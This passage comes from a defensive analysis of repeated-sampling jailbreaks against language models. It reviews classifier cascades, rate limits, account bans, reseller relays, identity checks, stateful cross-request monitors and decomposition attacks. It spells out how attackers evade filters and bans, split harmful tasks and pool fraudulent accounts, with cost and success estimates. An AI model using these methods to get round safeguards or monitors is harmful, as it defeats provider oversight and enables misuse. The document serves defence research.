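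A later version used smaller classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. On a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which gives an m of about 0.05, the value in the example above. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it raised computing costs by 23.7%. The attempts were not adapted to this version's weaknesses, so m might be higher for a persistent attacker. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

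### The 2026 successor

The first generation of classifiers judged requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit this with disguised wording that looked harmless unless the classifier saw both the request and the reply. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two other attacks, which split up the request and disguised the reply in ways that did not depend on the request, reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The researchers replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with its request, and dropped the separate reply classifier.

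They then reduced the computing required with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The miss rates don't multiply, as they would if two independent filters each checked every exchange, because the second classifier never receives what the first one misses. If the first misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses about 6% in total. The first classifier therefore has to be very sensitive, which is practical because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check, not a refusal.

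In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. It takes almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of an external classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. This is good evidence that combining different kinds of filter reduces the overlap in their errors, though none of those attackers was trying to fool the probe.

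The next table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
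| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Its lower rate of vulnerabilities could be luck. If it had been as weak as the first system, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

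The savings in computing are clearer. Anthropic puts the final system's computing overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of that drop came before the new design, since a later implementation of the old one had already reached 0.073%, according to the table.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Claude Fable 5's filters, which also cover cybersecurity, trigger in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and an older model may answer the blocked request. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that 2,000 submissions to a private bounty produced no jailbreaks, while other outside testers found a handful. By the 3/n rule,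 the bounty result puts the success rate of similar submissions below about 0.15%, but that limit doesn't apply to other methods.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that automated search has also succeeded against filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies developed additional mitigations, and the institute recommends layered defences and monitoring across requests.

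### A theoretical limit

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training cannot make a model safe if it leaves any weight on bad behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = w P_bad + (1 − w) P_good

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If each sentence of the prompt adds at least d on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bad component, those odds after k sentences are roughly w e^(dk), for small w. They reach even odds when k = ln(1/w)/d. To bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's limit, on a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem requires a prompt of

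k = [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d sentences

With w at one in a billion, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.4, so three sentences would be enough. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 of a sentence, whereas plain repetition would take a thousand times as many attempts. These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for older Llama models. In their agreeableness test on Llama 2 13B, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences.

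The theorem also covers a provider that draws n replies and shows only the least harmful one. If each reply is harmful with probability p, all n are harmful with probability p^n. At p = 0.001, drawing two replies instead of one raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 1,000 to a million, assuming the provider ranks replies perfectly. But if a prompt raises p to 0.99, all the replies in a set of 100 are harmful 37% of the time. Wolf and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only ln(n)/d more sentences to overcome this defence.

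The proof assumes that the mixture describes the model well. The bad component has to stay bad after any prompt, and the prompt has to keep favouring that component as more text is added. A nonzero chance of one harmful reply does not by itself establish these conditions. Wolf and colleagues could not isolate such a component in a real model, so they substituted a version of the model trained to behave badly.

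The theorem also doesn't give the number of attempts needed to find the prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^180 possible prompts of 40 tokens, and an attacker with a few thousand attempts can try almost none of them. The proof builds its prompts from the bad component's own text, which an outsider cannot sample separately from a closed model. A filter can also block the prompt or the reply, and Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could help. The theorem is therefore compatible with a three-sentence attack prompt that takes hundreds of thousands of queries to find.

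## Rate limits, prices and account checks

Training and filters lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A provider can also limit how fast a customer makes attempts, charge for each one, and close accounts that misuse the model. At current limits and prices, 10,000 attempts take about an hour or less and cost at most a few hundred dollars, so account closures may be a much bigger obstacle than rate limits or prices.

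### How rate limits work

A rate limit restricts how much a customer can use a model in a given period, usually a minute. Providers set separate limits on requests and tokens, and a customer who reaches either one has to slow down. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum instead of resetting at fixed times. A limit of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request a second, and a sudden burst can exceed it.

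Rate limits depend on the customer's usage tier. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer reaches the lowest paid tier by buying $5 of credit and the highest by buying $500. Google requires only a linked billing account for its first paid tier. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and may start new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud.

All three providers give preventing abuse as one reason for rate limits, along with fair access or managing load. But OpenAI's example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, and a harmful request counts toward the limits the same as any other. The limits also have to be high enough for a business that serves thousands of people through one account. To make 10,000 attempts take a month, a provider would have to set the limit at about 333 requests a day, which is too low for most commercial uses.

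### Ten thousand attempts from one account

SitePoint describes an earlier limit on Claude of 50 requests a minute, which would have allowed 10,000 attempts in three hours and 20 minutes. Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Start, now allows 4,000 requests a minute on the newest models, enough for 10,000 attempts in two and a half minutes. In practice, token limits slow an attacker more than request limits do.

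The next table is based on attempts that each use 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and on the rate limits of each provider's lowest paid tier. It leaves out Anthropic's reduced limits for new customers. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the price lists of OpenAI and Google. Google's figures date from July and August 2026, and the others from November.

| Model | Limit that applies first | Time for 10,000 attempts | Cost |
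|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100,000 output tokens a minute | 50 minutes | $216 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 400,000 output tokens a minute | 13 minutes | $108 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 400,000 output tokens a minute | 13 minutes | $2.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,000,000 tokens a minute | 7 minutes | $216 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,000,000 tokens a minute | 7 minutes | $54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $10 of spending per 10 minutes | about an hour | $64 |

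Gemini could take longer, because Google's page does not give the number of requests allowed per minute for each model.

The cost and duration of a run depend heavily on the length of the replies. If most replies are refusals of about 100 tokens, the run on Fable 5.2 costs $56 and takes ten minutes. If the model reasons at length and each attempt uses 5,000 output tokens, the run costs about $2,000 and takes over eight hours. It would exceed the Start tier's monthly spending cap of $500 after about 2,500 attempts. With p = 0.0001, that many attempts give a 22% chance of at least one success. A monthly cap can therefore restrict an attacker more than a per-minute limit, at least until the attacker moves to a higher tier. Attackers who can wait for results can halve the price by sending requests in batches.

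Competition has been pushing limits up and prices down. In September 2025, OpenAI raised its entry-level limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). At the old limit, the seven million tokens in the example would have taken almost four hours. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports a cut of about 80% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 20% less than Fable 5.1. A provider that raised prices or tightened limits enough to stop a determined attacker would probably lose many ordinary customers first.

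### The chance of success before a ban

Let h be the chance that any one attempt gets the account closed, which depends on how well the provider detects misuse. An attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − h), it fails without a ban and leaves the attacker where they started. If S is the chance of success before a ban, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)S

which gives

S = p / (p + h − ph)

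An attempt that brings both an answer and a ban counts as a success, because the attacker already has the reply.

If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of getting an answer (p = 0.0001) and a 1% chance of losing the account (h = 0.01), an account lasts 100 attempts on average, and the attacker has about a 1% chance (S) of getting an answer before losing it. An attacker who uses K accounts one after another succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − S)^K. This probability reaches 50% at 70 accounts and 90% at 232, and the attacker needs 101 accounts on average.

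When p is much smaller than h, S is close to p/h. Training that cuts p tenfold multiplies the number of accounts needed by about ten, and so does detection that raises h tenfold. Together they multiply it by about 100.

### The price of a new account

Bans do not change the total number of attempts an attacker needs, which is still 1/p on average. They add the cost of replacing accounts along the way. If an attempt costs c and a new account costs A, the average cost of one success is about

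(c + hA)/p + A

With h = 0.01, the risk of a ban adds 1% of the account's price to the cost of each attempt. An attempt on Fable 5.2 costs about two cents in the example above, so a $2 account adds another two cents and roughly doubles the cost. The next table shows the average total cost with p = 0.0001.

| Price of a new account | h = 0.001 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $230 | $320 | $1,200 |
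| $10 | $330 | $1,200 | $10,000 |
| $100 | $1,300 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $101,000 | $1,000,000 |

Better detection is worth much more when accounts are expensive to replace. If accounts cost $1, even a provider that closed the account after every attempt would raise the average cost only to about $10,000. If accounts cost $1,000, a provider that caught just one attempt in 1,000 would impose a higher cost.

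Opening an account takes money and time, and the attacker risks being traced. This burden is greater if the provider can link accounts. If each ban leads the provider to nine other accounts with the same owner, the attacker loses ten accounts at a time, and the overall burden is effectively ten times greater.

The formula assumes that a ban takes effect immediately. In the example, the limit on Fable 5.2 allows 200 attempts a minute. If the provider takes ten minutes to close the account, the attacker can make 2,000 attempts, which together have an 18% chance of success at p = 0.0001. If it takes an hour, the chance is 70%. Limiting new customers to ten requests a minute would reduce the chance over an hour to 6%. Rate limits are therefore more useful when combined with bans, because they give the provider time to notice the attack.

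A constant h is also a simplification, since evidence against an account builds up with each attempt. If attackers respond by abandoning accounts early, they need more accounts, so the price of each one again matters.

### How many accounts large operators have used

The best public evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's access restrictions.

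Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba campaign.

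These figures give a rough upper limit on h for this kind of traffic. The first three companies averaged about 670 exchanges per account and the Alibaba operation about 1,150. Even if Anthropic eventually banned every account, h was at most about 0.15% for the first three companies and 0.09% for Alibaba. At h = 0.0015 and p = 0.0001, an attacker would need only 11 accounts for an even chance of success. However, many distillation requests look harmless individually, so thousands of attempts at one dangerous request would probably lead to bans much sooner.

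A network of 20,000 accounts could withstand much stricter enforcement. With h = 0.01, it would have an 86% chance of getting an answer even if p were one in a million. Few attackers could build a network that large, but the resellers who already run such networks may sell access.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have since cut the data harvested in these campaigns by about 90% to 99%. That is a serious loss for a company that needs millions of exchanges to train a model, but it may matter much less to someone who wants one answer, since a 99% cut to the 28.8 million exchanges would still leave 288,000.

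### Resellers and cloud platforms

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a supply chain behind such networks. Merchants sell accounts, operators combine them into pools, and "relays" sell access to the pools. The ten cheapest relays Lenhard tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98% from official prices. They could not afford these discounts if they paid the list price, and Lenhard lists free-trial abuse and stolen cards among their methods. At a 95% discount, the $216 run on Fable 5.2 would cost about $11.

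Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) report in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that resellers use relays to forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. The provider sees the relay's account but not the person using it. If the provider bans an account, the relay can replace it, and the customer may not notice. The number of relays is uncertain. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the figure in the article's summary is over 10,800.

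A relay still has a reason to drop an attacker who causes many bans. If h is 0.01 and an account costs the relay $5, each attempt costs it an average of five cents in banned accounts and earns it about a tenth of a cent. The relay's operator may also be able to read the attacker's requests. Some sellers misrepresent what they sell, so the attacker could be sampling a weaker model than the one they paid for.

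Legitimate businesses can hide the end user too. Some cloud companies sell Claude on their own platforms and bill the customers themselves, so Anthropic may know less about who those customers are. The arrangement varies even within one cloud. AWS's *Rate limits* says that Anthropic manages the limits directly on one of the services that offer Claude to Amazon's cloud customers. The reseller networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own interface and third-party clouds, so no single company saw all of it. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI developers.

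A company that builds an app on a model may serve thousands of people through one account, so banning the account for one person's misuse cuts off all the others. OpenAI advises such companies to limit each user's activity and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the limit. Whether an attacker on such an app faces a meaningful h therefore depends partly on the app's developer.

### Identity checks

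Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, because a person can create many email addresses but has only one legal identity. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

These checks make accounts more expensive but do not stop people from trading them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks and brokers that create fake credentials. It also reports that parts of the market exploit people who provide biometric data, so stricter checks can harm people who have nothing to do with the attack. With p = 0.0001 and h = 0.01, an attacker would need about 100 identities on average. If each identity cost $100, one answer would cost about $10,000, which would deter many individuals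 but not a well-funded group.

These controls also burden legitimate customers. They have to give identity documents to a company that also holds their conversations, and a breach could expose both. People without accepted documents or payment cards may lose access, and so may independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Regional bans already exclude many ordinary users. Lenhard finds that the relays' customers include individual developers and small startups, many of them seeking low prices or access to models unavailable in their region.

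Providers also differ on which customers should have access, even when they know who the customers are. Anthropic does not sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to 台灣產經新聞網, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Current US export rules allow these sales.

### Trusted access for biology and cybersecurity

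A provider can reserve its most sensitive services for a smaller group that it has vetted, instead of checking everyone thoroughly. OpenAI lists a cybersecurity model under a trusted-access programme called Daybreak and a life-sciences model under one called Rosalind. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with lighter safeguards. Only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists in Anthropic's Project Glasswing can use Mythos 5.1.

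These programmes make it easier to keep strict filters on the public models, because some of the experts whose work the filters would block can use the restricted version. Vetting also raises A, because someone who loses access through misuse may lose their job and cannot easily requalify under another name. Vetting is the main barrier, because Mythos 5.1 costs the same as Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's life-sciences model costs the same as GPT-6 Astra.

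However, lighter safeguards may also make p much higher. If a restricted model answers a dangerous request half the time and h is 0.01, the chance of success before a ban is 99%, so bans can do little to stop a dishonest participant or someone who steals a participant's account. Safety then depends on admitting the right people and protecting their accounts, which becomes harder as the programme grows. A small programme is safer but leaves out more legitimate researchers, particularly those at institutions the provider does not know.

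## Monitoring across requests

Stateful monitoring uses a customer's history as well as the current request to decide whether to block a request or close an account. It suits repeated sampling because the attacker has to repeat the same suspicious behavior many times, and thousands of refused requests are much stronger evidence against a customer than one.

### What a repeated search leaves in the logs

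An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts to get one harmful answer leaves 9,999 failures in the provider's logs. Most are refusals or replies that a filter blocked, and the requests are identical or nearly so. A guided search leaves a series of requests that make small changes to earlier ones that nearly worked. Automated search against a filter is even easier to notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that one jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, and that the number flagged by the filter would get the attacker banned on a range of systems.

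Similarity between requests is poor evidence of an attack on its own. Developers send the same prompt thousands of times to test their software, apps put every customer's question into a fixed template, and some programs request many replies and keep the best one. The model answers most of these requests, so a monitor can better distinguish them from attacks if it also counts refusals and filter hits.

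If a monitor reacts only after 50 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding within those attempts depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At a p of 0.01, the attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success. This falls to 0.5% if training and filters have already cut p to 0.0001.

### Early versions for image classifiers

Stateful detection began with image classifiers. An attacker alters an image slightly until the classifier mislabels it, which takes thousands of queries with very similar images if the attacker can't see the classifier's internals. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing each account's recent queries and measuring how similar each new image is to them.

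Their detector converts each picture into a short list of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar lists to shifted or rotated copies of the same picture. It then averages the distance from the new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

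One standard attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while another took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates equal about one detection every 51 queries. This is close to the fastest rate the method allows, since it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and can clear the history after each detection. Attackers who disguised their queries still triggered at least 100 detections on average, so they would have needed at least 100 accounts.

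Later defences kept one history for all accounts and rejected similar queries instead of banning users, but better attacks defeated these too. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that used information from the defences' rejections to raise the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Loosening the definition of "similar" would catch more attacks but also reject more queries from ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that this trade-off allows.

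Also checking whether the classifier's scores depend on earlier scores can ease the trade-off. Scores show this dependence when an attacker chooses each query in response to the last result, but not when the queries are frames from a surveillance camera, even though the frames look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) used this difference to cut the false positive rate to 0.06, compared with 0.42 for an earlier method, while still detecting all the attacks. Repeating a fixed request would not produce this pattern, because the attacker ignores the earlier replies.

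An attacker using text can ask for the same thing in very different words, whereas the image attacks depend on small changes. But text also helps the defender, because a harmful request often reveals its purpose, while a slightly altered picture of a dog looks innocent.

### Linking similar requests in a graph

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The attackers in the study try to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. The detector, AdvGuard, links each new request to the most similar earlier one in the same session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Linked requests form a group, whose score is the sum of the similarities on its links.

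Once a group has 30 requests, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the rest of the session. A separate classifier checks each request individually to catch obvious attacks before a group forms.

In tests where one request in ten came from an attacker, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack requests and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. It also worked on types of attack that its designers had left out of training. The first stages should easily detect plain repetition, because thirty identical requests would have 29 links with the maximum similarity of 1, which gives the highest possible score for a group of that size. However, the final network was trained to recognize a different attack. AdvGuard also covers only one session at a time, so an attacker could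 start a new session with a clean history.

### Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests

Monitoring is harder when an attacker splits a harmful task into questions that the model will answer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure how well this works and whether a monitor can detect it. The benchmark needed questions that a weak model cannot answer and a strong, safety-trained model refuses to answer.

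The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, Claude models refused to help with it, and two weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions passed every filter, leaving 50 in biology. The researchers also made 15 in cybersecurity.

In the attack, a weak model with public weights splits a question into harmless-looking parts, a strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. Conventional jailbreaks raised this to at most 18.7%, and splitting raised it to 50.6%. Each method could make only 12 calls to the strong model per question. Splitting had less of an advantage on models that refused less often.

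Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, judging one request at a time, reached 0.60 on split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples from the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was harder than ordinary traffic would be, because the harmless examples came from questions on the same sensitive subjects.

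They then tried to detect harmful users instead of individual requests. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests fails if the attacker sends enough harmless ones in between. Theirs keeps a buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests in the user's history and has a model judge them together. Histories in the tests ran to as many as 400 requests. With the trained Llama-Guard model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

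The next table shows how many flags were correct when the detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases and attackers diluted their harmful requests with harmless ones.

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Correct flags, requests judged one at a time | Correct flags, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
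| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.05% | 17.4% |

When the detector judges requests one at a time, dilution makes its flags almost worthless. The buffer largely avoids this decline, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong at every level of dilution. The paper calls the share of wrong flags the false positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged. The bottom row is hard to interpret because a user with 400 requests, of which one in 4,000 is harmful on average, would have no harmful requests 90% of the time.

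### Why plain repetition should be easier to detect

No published study has tested these monitors on an attacker who repeats a harmful request. The claim that this attack is easier to detect than splitting up the task is therefore an inference, based partly on the benchmark's single-request results, where the classifier did better on jailbreaks than on split tasks. A repeated request also states its harmful purpose every time, and the model refuses nearly every attempt. Splitting a question leads to fewer refusals, as GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts.

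Hiding 12 harmful requests among ordinary ones at a rate of one in 100 takes about 1,200 requests in total, which a busy customer might send in a day. Hiding 10,000 attempts at the same rate takes a million requests, which costs more, takes longer and still leaves 10,000 similar requests in the request history.

A deterministic classifier that reads only the request and misses it once will also miss every identical repeat. The monitor then has to rely on the number of repeats, the refusals or the replies. Varying the wording makes the requests less alike but gives the classifier new chances to catch one. If it has a 20% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of the first ten.

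### Looking for patterns across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on repetition. It describes a monitor designed to catch attackers who divide a cybersecurity task among several accounts. The monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness, then clusters it with similar requests from all users. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Only a few requests needed this last step, so about 99% had almost no extra delay.

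The researchers hid attack campaigns in simulated traffic and compared the new monitor with an ordinary one that judged each conversation alone. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even if the attacker got answers to others. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and both monitors refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 66% of campaigns and the ordinary one caught 55%.

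Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities and full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check a set of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Those attackers were improving their jailbreaks rather than resampling a fixed request, but thousands of near-identical requests should produce at least as strong a pattern.

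*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider cannot tell from requests alone whether unlinked accounts are pooling their answers, which limits monitoring across accounts when attackers split a task. This limit should matter less when attackers repeat a request, because each request is harmful on its own and the provider can refuse the whole cluster without knowing who sent it.

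### False alarms among heavy users

If a monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags an innocent customer at least once grows with every request, just as repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success.

| Error rate per request | Customers flagged after 100 requests | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
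| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

A monitor that wrongly flags one in a million harmless requests will still flag about 1% of innocent customers who send 10,000 requests each. If a provider has 100,000 customers sending that many requests and ten of them are attackers, the monitor will flag about 1,000 innocent customers. Even if it also catches all ten attackers, only about 1% of the flagged accounts will belong to attackers.

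Published error rates are far higher than one in a million. In the test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the error rate was 1.47% of conversations. At that rate, a customer with 50 conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. That may be tolerable if the customer can rephrase the request, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a rule for closing accounts.

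Waiting for several flags before acting against an account greatly reduces false alarms. The final filter in Cunningham and colleagues' tests refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about five in every 10,000 requests. If these errors were independent, fewer than one in a million ordinary customers would reach 20 flags in 10,000 requests. An attacker who triggered the filter on half of their requests would reach 20 flags after about 40 attempts. If each attempt had a success probability of p = 0.0001, the attacker would have a 0.4% chance of having succeeded by then.

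In practice, errors are not independent, because some people's work resembles misuse. If 1% of a biologist's requests trigger the filter, the biologist reaches 20 hits after about 2,000 requests. A company that sends a million requests a day for its own customers would have about 500 hits daily at the ordinary rate. The provider could judge such accounts by the percentage of requests that trigger the filter, but an attacker could lower that percentage by adding harmless requests. Counting hits separately for each of the company's users avoids this, provided the company passes on reliable user identifiers.

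### Delayed review and bans

Because automatic flags are often wrong, providers have people check them before taking serious action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag possible violations in users' content and behaviour, and trained staff who then assess the flagged accounts and conversations in context. Users can appeal against bans, and OpenAI investigates more closely when a case suggests serious real-world harm.

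Anthropic's May 2025 report on safeguards for its more capable models lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. Offline monitoring can use methods that are slower and use more compute, because no customer is waiting for a reply. It can also connect events that look harmless on their own. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 targets and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

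Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. These cases confirm that monitoring leads to bans, but they cannot show how many attackers it missed or what the banned users obtained before they were banned.

Chen and colleagues suggested deliberately delaying a ban until the account had made a random number of further queries, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the detector. This would make it harder to learn from the defence's reactions, as the 2023 attack on image defences did. But each further request gives an attacker who is sampling repeatedly another chance to get a harmful output. A provider could avoid this by withholding replies during the delay, though the attacker might notice.

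An attacker who is banned still has any answers already received. If one answer is enough, closing the account an hour later only makes the next attack harder. A ban is more useful when the attacker needs several answers or has to ask follow-up questions to correct mistakes. The 2026 monitor and AdvGuard both act before the model replies, so they can prevent the harmful answer itself if they detect the pattern in time.

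### Retraining filters on detected attacks

Detected attacks also provide examples for improving filters. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this on jailbreaks of that period. Given one example of each type of attack, the best methods cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. They worked less well on new variants of the attacks, and they generally made the model refuse more harmless requests.

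Filters also need updating because attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. Over nine months, the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained the detector each week on new requests it had labeled itself, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

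This works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector that labels a completely new method harmless is then trained on that wrong label. The study also assumed that attackers were not trying to fool the detector. To find new methods, Piet and colleagues separate a suspected jailbreak from the question it carries, attach it to other questions known to be harmful, and check whether the model answers them. This check missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed.

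Both studies concern jailbreaks that people can reuse. An input found by random variation may work only occasionally, so a check that tries it only once per test question could miss it. For this kind of attack, training the filter on the whole run of failed attempts is probably more useful, because the provider has thousands of them and they show many altered forms of the same request.

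## Which interface features make search easier

A provider can also make attacks harder by limiting what its interface lets customers do. In a search, the attacker samples replies, scores them and builds on the best ones. Sampling settings let the attacker change how replies are sampled, log probabilities give a finer score than success or failure, and prefill lets the attacker continue from a chosen point in a reply.

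Anthropic and OpenAI removed several of these features from their newest models in 2026. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Feature restricted | Model | Month in 2026 | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Most uses no longer need it |
| Custom temperature, top-p and top-k | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | None in the release notes |
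| Forced tool calls | Claude Fable 5.1 | September | They skip the model's reasoning and lower quality |
| Changing the context before a reasoning block | Claude Fable 5.1, new accounts | September | Distillation |
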